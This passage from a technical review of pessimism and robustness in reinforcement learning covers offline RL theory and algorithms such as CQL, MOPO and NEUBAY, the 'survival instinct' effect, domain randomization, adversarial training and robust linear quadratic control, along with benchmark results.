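| MDP, C* ≥ 1 + 1/N | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |
| MDP, C* < 1 + 1/N | S/((1−γ)⁴N) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

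When C* is close to 1, the loss in the contextual bandit and the MDP shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N. This is the usual rate for imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert. Such an agent makes mistakes only in states missing from the expert's data, and the chance of meeting one is at most about S/N. The pessimistic method achieves the same rate and does not require prior knowledge that the data came from an expert.

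Problems with a single decision are an exception. If the best option makes up more than half of the data, the agent can choose the most common option. With 1,000 samples, 60% of them from the best option, the chance that this fails is less than one in 700 million. This rule is useless if the most common option is a bad one, but Rashidinejad et al. prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal over the whole range of C* without information about which case applies.

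Later work closed the gap for MDPs. With a Bernstein penalty, and with the whole dataset reused in every round, pessimistic value iteration needs about

SC* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples to get within ε of the best policy. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithms, when C* is above 2. This is the rate for a simulator that the agent can query freely, with C* in place of the number of actions A. Good records can therefore be worth more than a simulator sampled evenly, although the offline guarantee covers only the average over starting states, while the simulator's covers every state.

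### Penalties as worst cases

Subtracting a penalty has the same effect as planning for the worst model in an uncertainty set. For full speed, the Hoeffding penalty equals the loss from moving 0.43% of the probability from a state worth 50 to one worth 0, which a total variation ball of that radius allows. The variance term of the Bernstein penalty has the same form as the loss under a chi-squared ball whose radius shrinks like 1/N. In the machine example, the worst model in this ball has a 1.09% chance of breakdown, up from 1%.

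The economy setting shows why the Bernstein penalty needs its 1/N term. The records for that setting contain no breakdowns, and a chi-squared ball cannot give breakdowns any probability. Without the 1/N term, the agent would choose the economy setting.

A planner can also build the uncertainty set directly from all the models that fit the data well enough. This is the first step of Blanchet and colleagues' double pessimism. Jiang and Xie point out that planning for the worst of these models is a robust MDP in which the data determine the set, so the quality of the set depends on coverage. The set can also link errors at different states, which separate penalties cannot do.

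The planner can also maximize the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. The reference policy's improvement over itself is always 0, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least 0. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference policy.

### Large state spaces

If states are camera images, almost no image appears in the data twice, so counting visits is useless. One alternative ignores states and reweights whole recorded runs by how likely the new policy was to produce them. If each run consists of 20 random choices between two actions, only about one run in a million matches a given deterministic policy, so this method needs far too much data.

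Most methods instead choose a value function from a limited class F, for example the functions that a particular neural network can represent. Jiang and Xie describe a pessimistic method of this kind. For each policy, it keeps the functions in F that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the data, and it scores the policy by the lowest starting value among them. The loss of the highest-scoring policy is at most about

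(V_max / (1−γ)) √( C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible return, C_π is the coverage coefficient for the comparison policy, n is the number of recorded transitions, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The number of states does not appear.

This requires two assumptions about the function class F. First, F must contain the true value function of every candidate policy, a condition called realizability. Second, F must be Bellman complete for the comparison policy, meaning that one Bellman update of any function in F under that policy gives another function in F. Enlarging F makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the updates of the added functions must also be in F.

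In supervised learning, a function class that contains the right answer is usually enough. Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that this condition, called realizability, is not enough to estimate a policy's value accurately from a reasonable amount of fixed data, even when the data have good coverage. The difficulty also affects tuning, because standard methods need a further assumption to identify the correct one of two candidate value functions, even when one is exactly right. One algorithm avoids that assumption by grouping state-action pairs to which both candidates give similar values, but it needs the data to satisfy a stronger and more complicated coverage condition.

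Scoring every policy would take far too long. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this if the agent can put an error bar on each prediction. This is possible in linear MDPs, where a known list of features describes each state-action pair and every Bellman update is linear in those features. The method penalizes a pair heavily when it combines features in a way the data rarely show. Jin and colleagues proved that this method is optimal up to factors of the number of features and the horizon. Neural networks have no equally reliable error bars, so deep offline algorithms use approximations that lose the guarantee.

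### Is pessimism optimal?

Xiao and colleagues questioned the optimality claims by studying a single choice among k options, with nᵢ trials of option i. They compared rules that pick the highest value of

average reward of option i + α/√nᵢ

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Every α within the usual confidence range provably has nearly the same worst-case regret, of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of trials. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

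This does not contradict the earlier results, because the worst cases cover different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials and let any option be the best, including the one with the fewest trials, so every rule can do badly. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix C*, which guarantees that the best option has at least a certain share of the data. On those problems, the pessimistic rule succeeds, but the greedy rule can fail no matter how much data it has.

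Xiao and colleagues also showed that no rule can be close to the best on every individual problem. In a choice between two options, a rule that favours the better one hardly ever makes a mistake and a rule that favours the other does much worse, but the agent does not know which option is better. For any rule, there is a problem where its regret exceeds that of the best reasonable rule by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min.

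Pessimism wins on more of these problems. Suppose m of the k options, picked at random, have plenty of data and the others have one trial each. Optimism has the better regret bound only if the well-tested options are exactly the m worst. With two options and m = 1, this happens half the time, but with ten options and m = 5, it happens at most once in 252. In simulations of actual regret, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

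Xiao and colleagues then proposed a criterion that does single out pessimism. It compares a rule's regret with the error an agent would make in estimating the best option's value if it were told which option was best. That error is small when the old treatment is best, so the criterion allows little regret. If the new treatment is best, even a clinic that knew this could not estimate its value well from two patients, so the criterion allows a large regret. The pessimistic rule's regret stays within a logarithmic factor of this standard on every problem, while the greedy and optimistic rules can exceed it by any factor. But the criterion favors the same property that the central inequality establishes for pessimism, so it describes what pessimism is good at without proving that every agent should want it.

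Regret may also be the wrong measure for a rule that maximizes worst-case return, as Jiang and Xie note. Suppose the new treatment had helped 12 patients out of 12. Its lower bound would be 0.61, so a pessimistic clinic would still keep the old treatment, whose lower bound is 0.66. But a clinic that wanted to limit its regret would switch, because its regret per patient could be as high as 0.34 if it kept the old treatment and at most 0.135 if it switched.

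The choice of rule should therefore depend partly on who produced the data. Doctors tend to repeat treatments that work, so the common ones in their records are probably good, and pessimism suits such data. If the records came from a programme that had mainly tested treatments that failed, an untried treatment would probably be better.

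## Offline algorithms in practice and the case against built-in pessimism

Visit counts are useless for a robot that learns from recorded joint angles and motor commands, so it has to estimate values with a neural network. The network gives a value for every possible action, including those that nobody has tried.

Overestimated values feed into the estimates for earlier states, as in any large MDP. An agent that could act would try an overvalued action, earn less than it expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for agents that collect their own data, on fixed records of a half-trained simulated runner. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, soft actor-critic scored −4.3, while copying the recorded actions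 scored 36.1.

### How deep offline methods build in caution

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. BEAR restricts the agent to actions the data-collecting policy might have taken, and BRAC subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. Both also discourage the agent from doing anything new. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. BEAR and BRAC scored lower, while MOPO, which simulates actions outside the data, scored 4,017.

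Conservative Q-learning (CQL) acts on the values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the learned policy π prefers and pushes up the values of recorded actions. If the values were stored in a table, each update would give

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α [ π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1 ]

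where y is the ordinary Bellman target, π_D is the data-collecting policy and α sets the strength of the push. If π always takes an action that π_D took 10% of the time, that action's value falls by 9α and the values of the other actions rise by α. Averaged over the actions π takes, the fall is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so it is never negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the estimated value of the policy a lower bound, although the values of individual actions can still be too high. With more data, a smaller α is enough.

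MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, learn a model and train the policy partly or wholly on simulated experience. Each uses an ensemble, a group of networks that learn to predict the next state independently of one another. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and λ is the penalty weight. If u never understated the model's error, the simulated return would be a lower bound on the true one, and the pessimism guarantee would follow. The theory also sets λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.98, λ is 49, so an error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities costs 0.49 per step, about half the largest possible reward.

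According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL compares the networks' predictions and, if any two differ by more than a threshold, sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, which has a negative reward and which the agent can never leave. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has the advantage of letting the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

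*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the model pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase its reward in the model and updating the model to reduce that reward while still predicting the recorded transitions well. The model therefore becomes pessimistic where there are no recorded transitions to constrain it. This is robust planning in which gradient descent searches for the worst model. As with other uncertainty sets that link states, the search may miss that model, so the lower bound the paper cites for the exact problem need not hold for the trained agent.

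### Where these methods stand now

Researchers now use these methods mainly as baselines. On 12 datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking from D4RL, the most widely used offline benchmark, Ni and colleagues report average scores of 61.6 for CQL, 68.9 for RAMBO and 70.3 for MOPO. The best method in their comparison, VIPO from 2025, averages 83.6. It is still conservative, but its penalty is based on inconsistency in the value function.

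Other recent work also keeps the caution but tries to apply it more precisely. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, update values from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. This reduces excessive pessimism by moving the estimates towards the rewards the data-collecting policy actually received. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's idea of ending simulated runs where the model is unreliable, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halting state.

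Published scores probably overstate how well all of these methods would perform in practice. Researchers commonly choose an algorithm's settings by testing the trained policies in the true environment, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge doing. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that such hidden tuning makes comparisons unfair. The tuning also defeats the purpose of learning offline, because a hospital, for example, cannot test twenty values of λ on its patients.

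The penalty may also fail to preserve good behaviour already in the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often falls short of expert performance even when the dataset includes an expert's records. In the original experiments, which included a hopping robot task with a mixture of expert and weaker data, MOPO scored 23.7 on that task, compared with 111.9 for simply copying the recorded actions.

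### What ensemble disagreement measures

MOPO's u combines randomness in the environment with uncertainty due to limited data. Each network predicts a spread of next states, and the spread is wide wherever outcomes are random, even if the data establish the exact probabilities. An agent that uses u therefore avoids a gamble with known odds as if the odds were unknown. Ni and colleagues instead measure how far the networks' average predictions differ, which comes closer to isolating the uncertainty due to limited data.

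But the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. The networks are trained on the same data and usually have the same design, so they may extrapolate in the same direction. Yu and colleagues say that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and Rigter and colleagues cite the unreliability of such estimates as a reason not to use them.

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) try to make disagreement within an ensemble of value networks dependable by training for it. They add a term that pushes each network's predictions away from their usual targets on data from altered simulators. They allow deployment only if the networks agree on a small sample of data from the place where the robot will work. This teaches the ensemble to disagree about the alterations the designers thought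 of, but it may still agree about others.

Because u is only roughly proportional to the true error, λ has to correct the scale of u as well as set the level of caution. Suppose an ensemble's average estimate is 0.7 for an untried action and 0.5 for a familiar one, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.03. The agent chooses the untried action if λ is below 0.74. If all the uncertainties were twice as large, the threshold would be 0.37. No value of λ can help where the ensemble's estimate is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

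### Policies that change their minds

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, object that these methods all fix the policy once training ends. In one of their examples, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. The agent learned to read such pictures from a limited dataset, so it sometimes misreads a new one.

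Suppose one door has a 70% chance of being unlocked and the other three have 10% each. A fixed policy that picks the likeliest door gets out 70% of the time and otherwise pushes at the same locked door until time runs out. A policy with memory can rule out each door that fails, so it always gets out, after 1.6 tries on average. Pessimism doesn't help the fixed policy, which fails because it keeps trying the same door.

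Ghosh and his co-authors treat offline reinforcement learning as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which they call an epistemic POMDP. Each run takes place in an environment drawn from those that fit the data, and the agent isn't told which one. They prove that the best policy generally depends on what the agent has seen so far, and that even the best memoryless policy, cautious or not, can do far worse.

APE-V, an algorithm from Ghosh and colleagues, trains several value functions and a policy that takes each function's current weight as input. The weights start equal, and after every step the agent shifts weight away from the value functions that predicted badly. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a conservative version. With 1,000 training mazes, APE-V solved 79% and the conservative version 75%, a difference within the margin of error. Gains on D4RL were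 also small. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct possibilities to choose between.

### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues extended the idea with NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", released in December 2025 and presented at ICML 2026. In their test on a machine with one unseen arm, a large penalty kept the agent on the familiar arm because the ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about the unseen one.

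Briefly trying the unseen arm risks a small loss for a larger possible gain. The familiar arm earns 50 on average over 100 turns. Suppose the agent tries the unseen arm ten times and then judges correctly which is better. On average, it will lose 3 if the unseen arm gives a reward 20% of the time and gain 30 if it does so 80% of the time.

In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimation it was there to prevent. NEUBAY controls this with long simulated runs. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of an action is

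r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴQ

where the r̂ terms are predicted rewards and Q is the network's estimate of everything afterwards. Most of the overestimation comes from Q. With γ = 0.99, a five-step run leaves 95% of Q's error in the estimate, and a run of 256 steps leaves about 8%.

The model's errors build up over long runs, so NEUBAY ends a run when the ensemble's predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalizes the networks' internal signals, which limits how far a prediction can drift in one step. It uses 100 networks and picks one at random for each whole run, so that the agent can learn which model it is in. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and his co-authors cut runs off earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to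 22.5 because the agent badly overestimated its values.

NEUBAY therefore still depends on ensemble uncertainty. It uses disagreement within the ensemble to determine how far to rely on the simulator, but does not treat the unfamiliar region as bad.

NEUBAY beat the previous best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. On a simulated two-legged walker with medium-quality data, it scored 106.4, up from the previous best of 95.5. But it trailed the best conservative method on each group of datasets as a whole. It scored 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, 64.7 against 73.3 on similar tasks from the NeoRL benchmark, and 28.8 against 64.9 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

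NEUBAY's results depended on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Poor data leave plenty of room for improvement, but when the data contain only a narrow set of decent runs, the model has little to learn from and the agent does better by staying close to those runs.

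Ni and his co-authors also put the penalty back and varied its weight, scaled so that 1 is the average uncertainty in the dataset. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scores zero.

| Datasets | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
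| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties lowered scores on average, but the comparison favours λ = 0 because the other settings were tuned without a penalty. The averages also hide large gains on some datasets. With the right λ, the score on medium-quality hopping data rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and each dataset that gained this much needed a different λ.

It is less clear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting. A version without memory scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, not far below the full version, and slightly outperformed it on NeoRL (66.8 against 64.7). Removing memory sharply lowered the score only in AntMaze, from 43.2 to 1.3. Most of these tasks test an agent in the environment that produced the data, where it has little to find out. The results are better evidence that long simulated runs can replace a penalty than that agents benefit from exploring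 after deployment.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) call for benchmarks that score an agent over several episodes, so that it can use what it learns in the first to do better in later ones. They argue that pessimism has a hidden drawback when training continues after deployment. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, the agent rarely tries it in later training and may never discover that it was good.

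### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number or its own negative. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. With several datasets, agents trained on the wrong rewards hopped better than the policy that had produced the data, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, although those rewards did not encourage it.

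Pessimism and the way the data were recorded together explain this. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that would take it outside the data, now or later. Recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so the only long runs were those in which it stayed upright. The agent therefore has to keep hopping to stay within the data. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent does well if either the reward is right or every way of staying within the data is good.

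The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. In the halfcheetah task, every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps however badly it goes, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the data. Varied data also weakened the effect, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. The effect also depended on the algorithm. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on every dataset for the two-legged walker, while two provably pessimistic methods did well on the more biased datasets.

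Pessimism, then, only encourages the agent to stay in situations the data cover. Whether that is safe depends on who collected the data and when they stopped recording. If the engineers had left the recorder running after each fall, the data would include many hours of a robot lying on the floor, and pessimism would not discourage the agent from lying there. Li and his co-authors also warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

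Engineers can use the effect deliberately. On a set of safety tasks, Li and his co-authors deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and then ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed comparably to the best specialized safety method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where they broke the safety rules more.

The finding also complicates the benchmark comparisons. The medium-quality hopping data, on which a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score, have one of the clearest links between the length of a run and its score. The penalty may have helped there because staying within the data meant staying upright. But this can't fully explain the result, since the medium-quality walker data have a similar bias and NEUBAY set its record on them without a penalty. Li and his co-authors recommend training every offline algorithm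 on wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of its performance comes from the reward and how much from the data.

### When exploring costs too much

An adaptive agent learns by trying actions in its environment. Jiang and Xie point out that in medicine, education and online services, that environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately. This is why researchers turned to fixed data. A trial of the unseen arm that loses 3 units of reward on a slot machine could, in medicine, mean giving ten patients a worse treatment.

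Some mistakes also end the chance to learn from them. Suppose the unseen arm's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a single pull would reveal it exactly, and that pull might destroy the machine. Over 100 turns, exploring has an expected return of about 62 if the machine survives, compared with 50 for staying with the familiar arm. An agent that maximizes expected return would explore as long as the chance of destruction was below about 20%. If the designers count the loss of the machine as a further penalty of 1,000, that limit falls to about 1.2%. As with the robot that a slip would destroy, the agent is this cautious only if the designers include the damage in its reward and the probability of damage in its beliefs.

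An ensemble may badly understate that probability. If no recorded run ends in destruction, a hundred networks trained on those runs may all predict that the machine survives, and the agent will explore without caution. A penalty for unfamiliarity can work even if nobody imagined the accident, but only if the ensemble identifies the situation as unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in situations it has not encountered.

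The critics of pessimism accept much of this. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation at test time, and suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical ones. In a later position paper, they add that an adaptive agent can still be moderately conservative. It could explore freely among actions it can undo, such as entering a side street that may be blocked, and keep the penalty for actions it can't undo.

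## Domain randomization and adversarial training

Unlike an offline agent, an agent that trains in a simulator can try any action and fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. But the simulator's friction, masses and delays are estimates too, and a policy trained on one set of values may come to depend on their errors. Robotics engineers therefore usually vary these values during training.

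### Training on a range of simulators

Domain randomization repeats a simple loop:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain parameter from a chosen range, usually uniformly.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in a simulator with those values.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Because the episodes come from all over the range, the updates push the policy towards a high average return:

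max over π of E over ξ ~ D of J(π, ξ)

Here ξ is the list of simulator parameters, D is the distribution they come from, and J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return in the simulator with parameters ξ. The objective is the average over models from the Bayesian section, with D as the prior.

Suppose engineers train the two-path robot in simulators whose slip probability ranges from 0 to 0.5. The robot takes the short path because that path is worth 7.5 on average, although it is worth only 5 in the worst simulator. If the engineers widen the range to 0–0.9, the short path's average falls to 5.5 and the robot takes the long path.

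Real projects vary many parameters at once. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a legged robot to explore mazes, varies trunk mass, joint friction, ground friction, gravity, motor strength and other parameters. The training also delays the robot's height measurements by up to 60 milliseconds, shifts its position estimate by up to 20 centimetres and pushes the robot at up to 0.3 metres per second. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to work in kitchens, varies the coefficient of static friction between 0.7 and 1.0 and turns the camera by up to 5 degrees.

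### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a second learner that tries to lower the agent's return. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary applies forces to the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The agent and the adversary take turns learning.

In M2TD3 (2022), the adversary picks the simulator's parameters. The method extends TD3, a standard algorithm whose critics estimate returns, by giving the critics the parameters as an additional input. They can then estimate the policy's return for any parameters in the range. The adversary moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this estimate, and the policy changes its actions to raise it.

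EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, draws many simulators, runs the policy once in each, and trains only on the worst fraction of the runs, such as the worst tenth. It therefore maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over that fraction, instead of the average over all runs or the worst case. It does not use a second learner.

For the two-path robot with slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5, an adversary would choose 0.5 and the robot would take the long path. Under CVaR, the result depends on whether the designers rank simulators or runs. The short path averages 6.25 over the worst half of the simulators, which beats the long path's 6. But a quarter of runs on the short path end in a slip, so it averages only 5 over the worst half of the runs. EPOpt ranks runs, so it doesn't distinguish low returns caused by bad luck from those caused by a bad simulator.

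### Why the two learners may not settle

In the earlier drone example, the drone aims for the left pad with probability a, and the wind blows left with probability p. The drone succeeds with probability ap + (1−a)(1−p), and the highest success probability it can guarantee is 0.5, by setting a = 0.5. Suppose the drone and an adversary that controls p both improve by small gradient steps. When the wind mostly blows left, the drone aims left more often. The adversary then makes the wind blow right more often, the drone starts aiming right more often, and the cycle repeats.

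The pair circles the solution, (0.5, 0.5), instead of approaching it. If both take a step of size η at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1+4η²). With η = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 grows to 0.5 in about 80 steps. Whenever training stops, the drone is likely to favour one side, which an opponent could exploit.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, warn that gradient methods can also stop at a point where no small step helps either the agent or the adversary, even though the policy does not solve the robust problem. One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries, so that the agent cannot specialize in beating one.

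The adversary may also learn faster than the agent, or push too hard. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out that an adversary with no limit on its force can keep raising the agent's cost by pushing harder. They train the adversary to maximize the ratio of the agent's total cost to the total squared force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples.

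On a cart balancing a two-part pole, their agent had the lowest cost of the methods they compared at every force level, including one stronger than any in training. It also did best in eight of nine combinations of masses. The advantage was smaller on an easier one-part pole, and they tested no larger robots. One flaw in the ratio is that an adversary could raise it by pushing ever more gently, because the cost stays positive as the force goes to zero. A constant in the update rule weakens that incentive.

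An adversary that stays within its limits can still choose simulators from which the agent learns little. In a simulated four-legged "ant", the worst case has almost no mass or friction, and the body moves chaotically. Regret-based training, discussed later, is designed to avoid such cases. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small uncertainty set and enlarge it as the agent improves. Their method raised returns under perturbations by an average of 24.1% compared with fixed or hand-designed schedules.

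### Worst-case and average scores

The RRLS benchmark compares these approaches on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters such as ground friction and torso mass. Every method was built on TD3, trained ten times for five million steps, and tested on a grid of parameter values covering the whole range. The ranges are wide. For example, the walking robot's friction varies from 0.1 to 4.0, with a default of 0.7.

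Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, proposed a method without simultaneous learners, called IWOCS (incremental worst-case search):

1. Train an ordinary agent in one simulator.
2. Search the range for the simulator in which the current policy does worst.
3. Train another ordinary agent for that simulator and add it to the collection.
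4. Form a new policy that, in each state, follows the agent with the lowest estimate of its own return.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the worst return found matches the policy's own estimate.

The lowest of the agents' estimates is the pessimistic one, as in robust planning. The policy ignores an agent's estimate if a model of that agent's simulator predicted the last transition badly. If it ignores every estimate, it uses a policy trained with domain randomization instead.

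The table gives both studies' results on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0. M2TD3 scores 1 where it beats TD3 and −1 where it does worse. The figures after ± measure variation over ten training runs.

| Method | Worst case, 5 settings | Average, 5 settings | Worst case, 11 settings | Average, 11 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 1.21 ± 0.24 |
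| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 | 0.00 ± 0.07 | −1.71 ± 0.48 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.13 | 0.45 ± 0.29 |
| IWOCS | not tested | not tested | 1.88 ± 0.26 | 3.01 ± 0.62 |

Domain randomization performed better than M2TD3 on average but worse in the worst case, as their objectives would suggest. RARL is harder to recommend because it did worse on average than an agent with no robust training, and its worst-case performance was below that of domain randomization in both studies.

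IWOCS led on both measures, but much of its lead comes from two settings with the hopping robot, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its worst-case score averages 1.08, barely above M2TD3's. It did poorly on the ant. IWOCS also builds on soft actor-critic, while the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper that used different base algorithms, so some of the gain may not come from the search. Nor is IWOCS guaranteed to reach the robust value, because the search can stop too early.

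Variation between runs makes some rankings unreliable. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3 had a worst-case score of 1.00 ± 3.32 and domain randomization 0.04 ± 4.10, so training each method once could easily produce the opposite order.

### Pessimism inside domain randomization

Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, add pessimism by changing only the critic's loss. An ordinary critic minimizes squared error, so it learns the mean of its targets. Their critic weights squared errors by 1 − τ when its estimate is too high and by τ when it is too low, so it learns the τ-expectile, which is below the mean when τ is less than 0.5.

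Suppose the slip probability is 0.2, so the short path pays 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 8. With τ = 0.2, the expectile m has to satisfy

0.2 × 0.8 × (10 − m) = 0.8 × 0.2 × m

which gives m = 5. This is also a worst-case expectation. Nature may multiply the odds of a slip by up to (1 − τ)/τ, or 4 here, which raises them from 1:4 to 1:1. The slip probability becomes 0.5 and the path is worth 5.

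Clavier and colleagues combined this critic with domain randomization and tested it on five robots, each with one, two or three uncertain parameters. Its worst-case performance was better than M2TD3's in 9 of the 15 settings, and its average performance was better in 14. Compared with plain domain randomization, it had better worst-case performance in 10 settings and better average performance in 8. Some margins were tiny compared with the variation between runs. Clavier and colleagues had to choose τ by hand because their automatic method chooses it based on whether returns improve, and under domain randomization returns also change with the simulator.

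*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger benchmark, put 17 robust algorithms for online, offline and safety-constrained learning into one library and tested them under 273 perturbation settings, including sensor noise, delays, changed physics and changes in the task's visual cues. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the perturbations grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so an engineer has to test methods on the changes that matter for the task.

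### What theory adds for linear systems

In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The controller pays a quadratic cost for large states and large inputs. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, suppose that engineers run N experiments, estimate the system's parameters and draw a confidence region around the estimate. They compare three ways to design a controller:

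- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the region.
- Robust control minimizes the largest regret over the region. (The usual version minimizes the largest cost.)

For large N, the proven bounds on the excess cost are, up to constants, tr(HF⁻¹)/N for the first two and d‖HF⁻¹‖/N for robust control. Here d is the number of unknown parameters, F measures how much each experiment reveals about them, and H measures how sharply errors in them raise the cost. The trace, tr, adds up the effect of errors in every direction, while the robust bound treats every direction as if it were the worst one. For example, if HF⁻¹ is diagonal with one entry of 10 and nine of 1, then tr(HF⁻¹) is 19 and d‖HF⁻¹‖ is 100.

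Earlier work had shown that no method can beat the rate with the trace. Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomization achieves this rate. For robust control they proved only an upper bound, which improves the previous rate from 1/√N to 1/N. They conjecture that robust control is slower, but they have no lower bound, so it might match the other two.

Caution matters more when data is scarce. In one of their examples, a quantity grows by 5% per step if left alone, but the engineers estimate 1%. The objective penalizes control heavily, so the certainty-equivalent controller, which treats the estimate as exact, counteracts only 4.24 percentage points of the growth. The quantity keeps growing by 0.76% per step, and the long-run cost is infinite. A robust controller whose uncertainty range includes 5% stabilizes the quantity.

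Fujinami and colleagues proved that, for many systems, the guarantee for robust control requires fewer experiments than the known guarantee for certainty equivalence. They conjecture that domain randomization needs a number in between, though its proven guarantee requires even more experiments than the one for certainty equivalence. In 500 simulated trials on a system with three state variables, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, domain randomization improved faster than robust control.

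Averaging can protect against failure here because the penalty for failure is infinite. If the controller leaves any positive share of the sampled systems unstable, the average penalty is infinite, so domain randomization has to stabilize almost all of them. The two-path robot's penalty for a slip is only 10, so a high average return can hide it.

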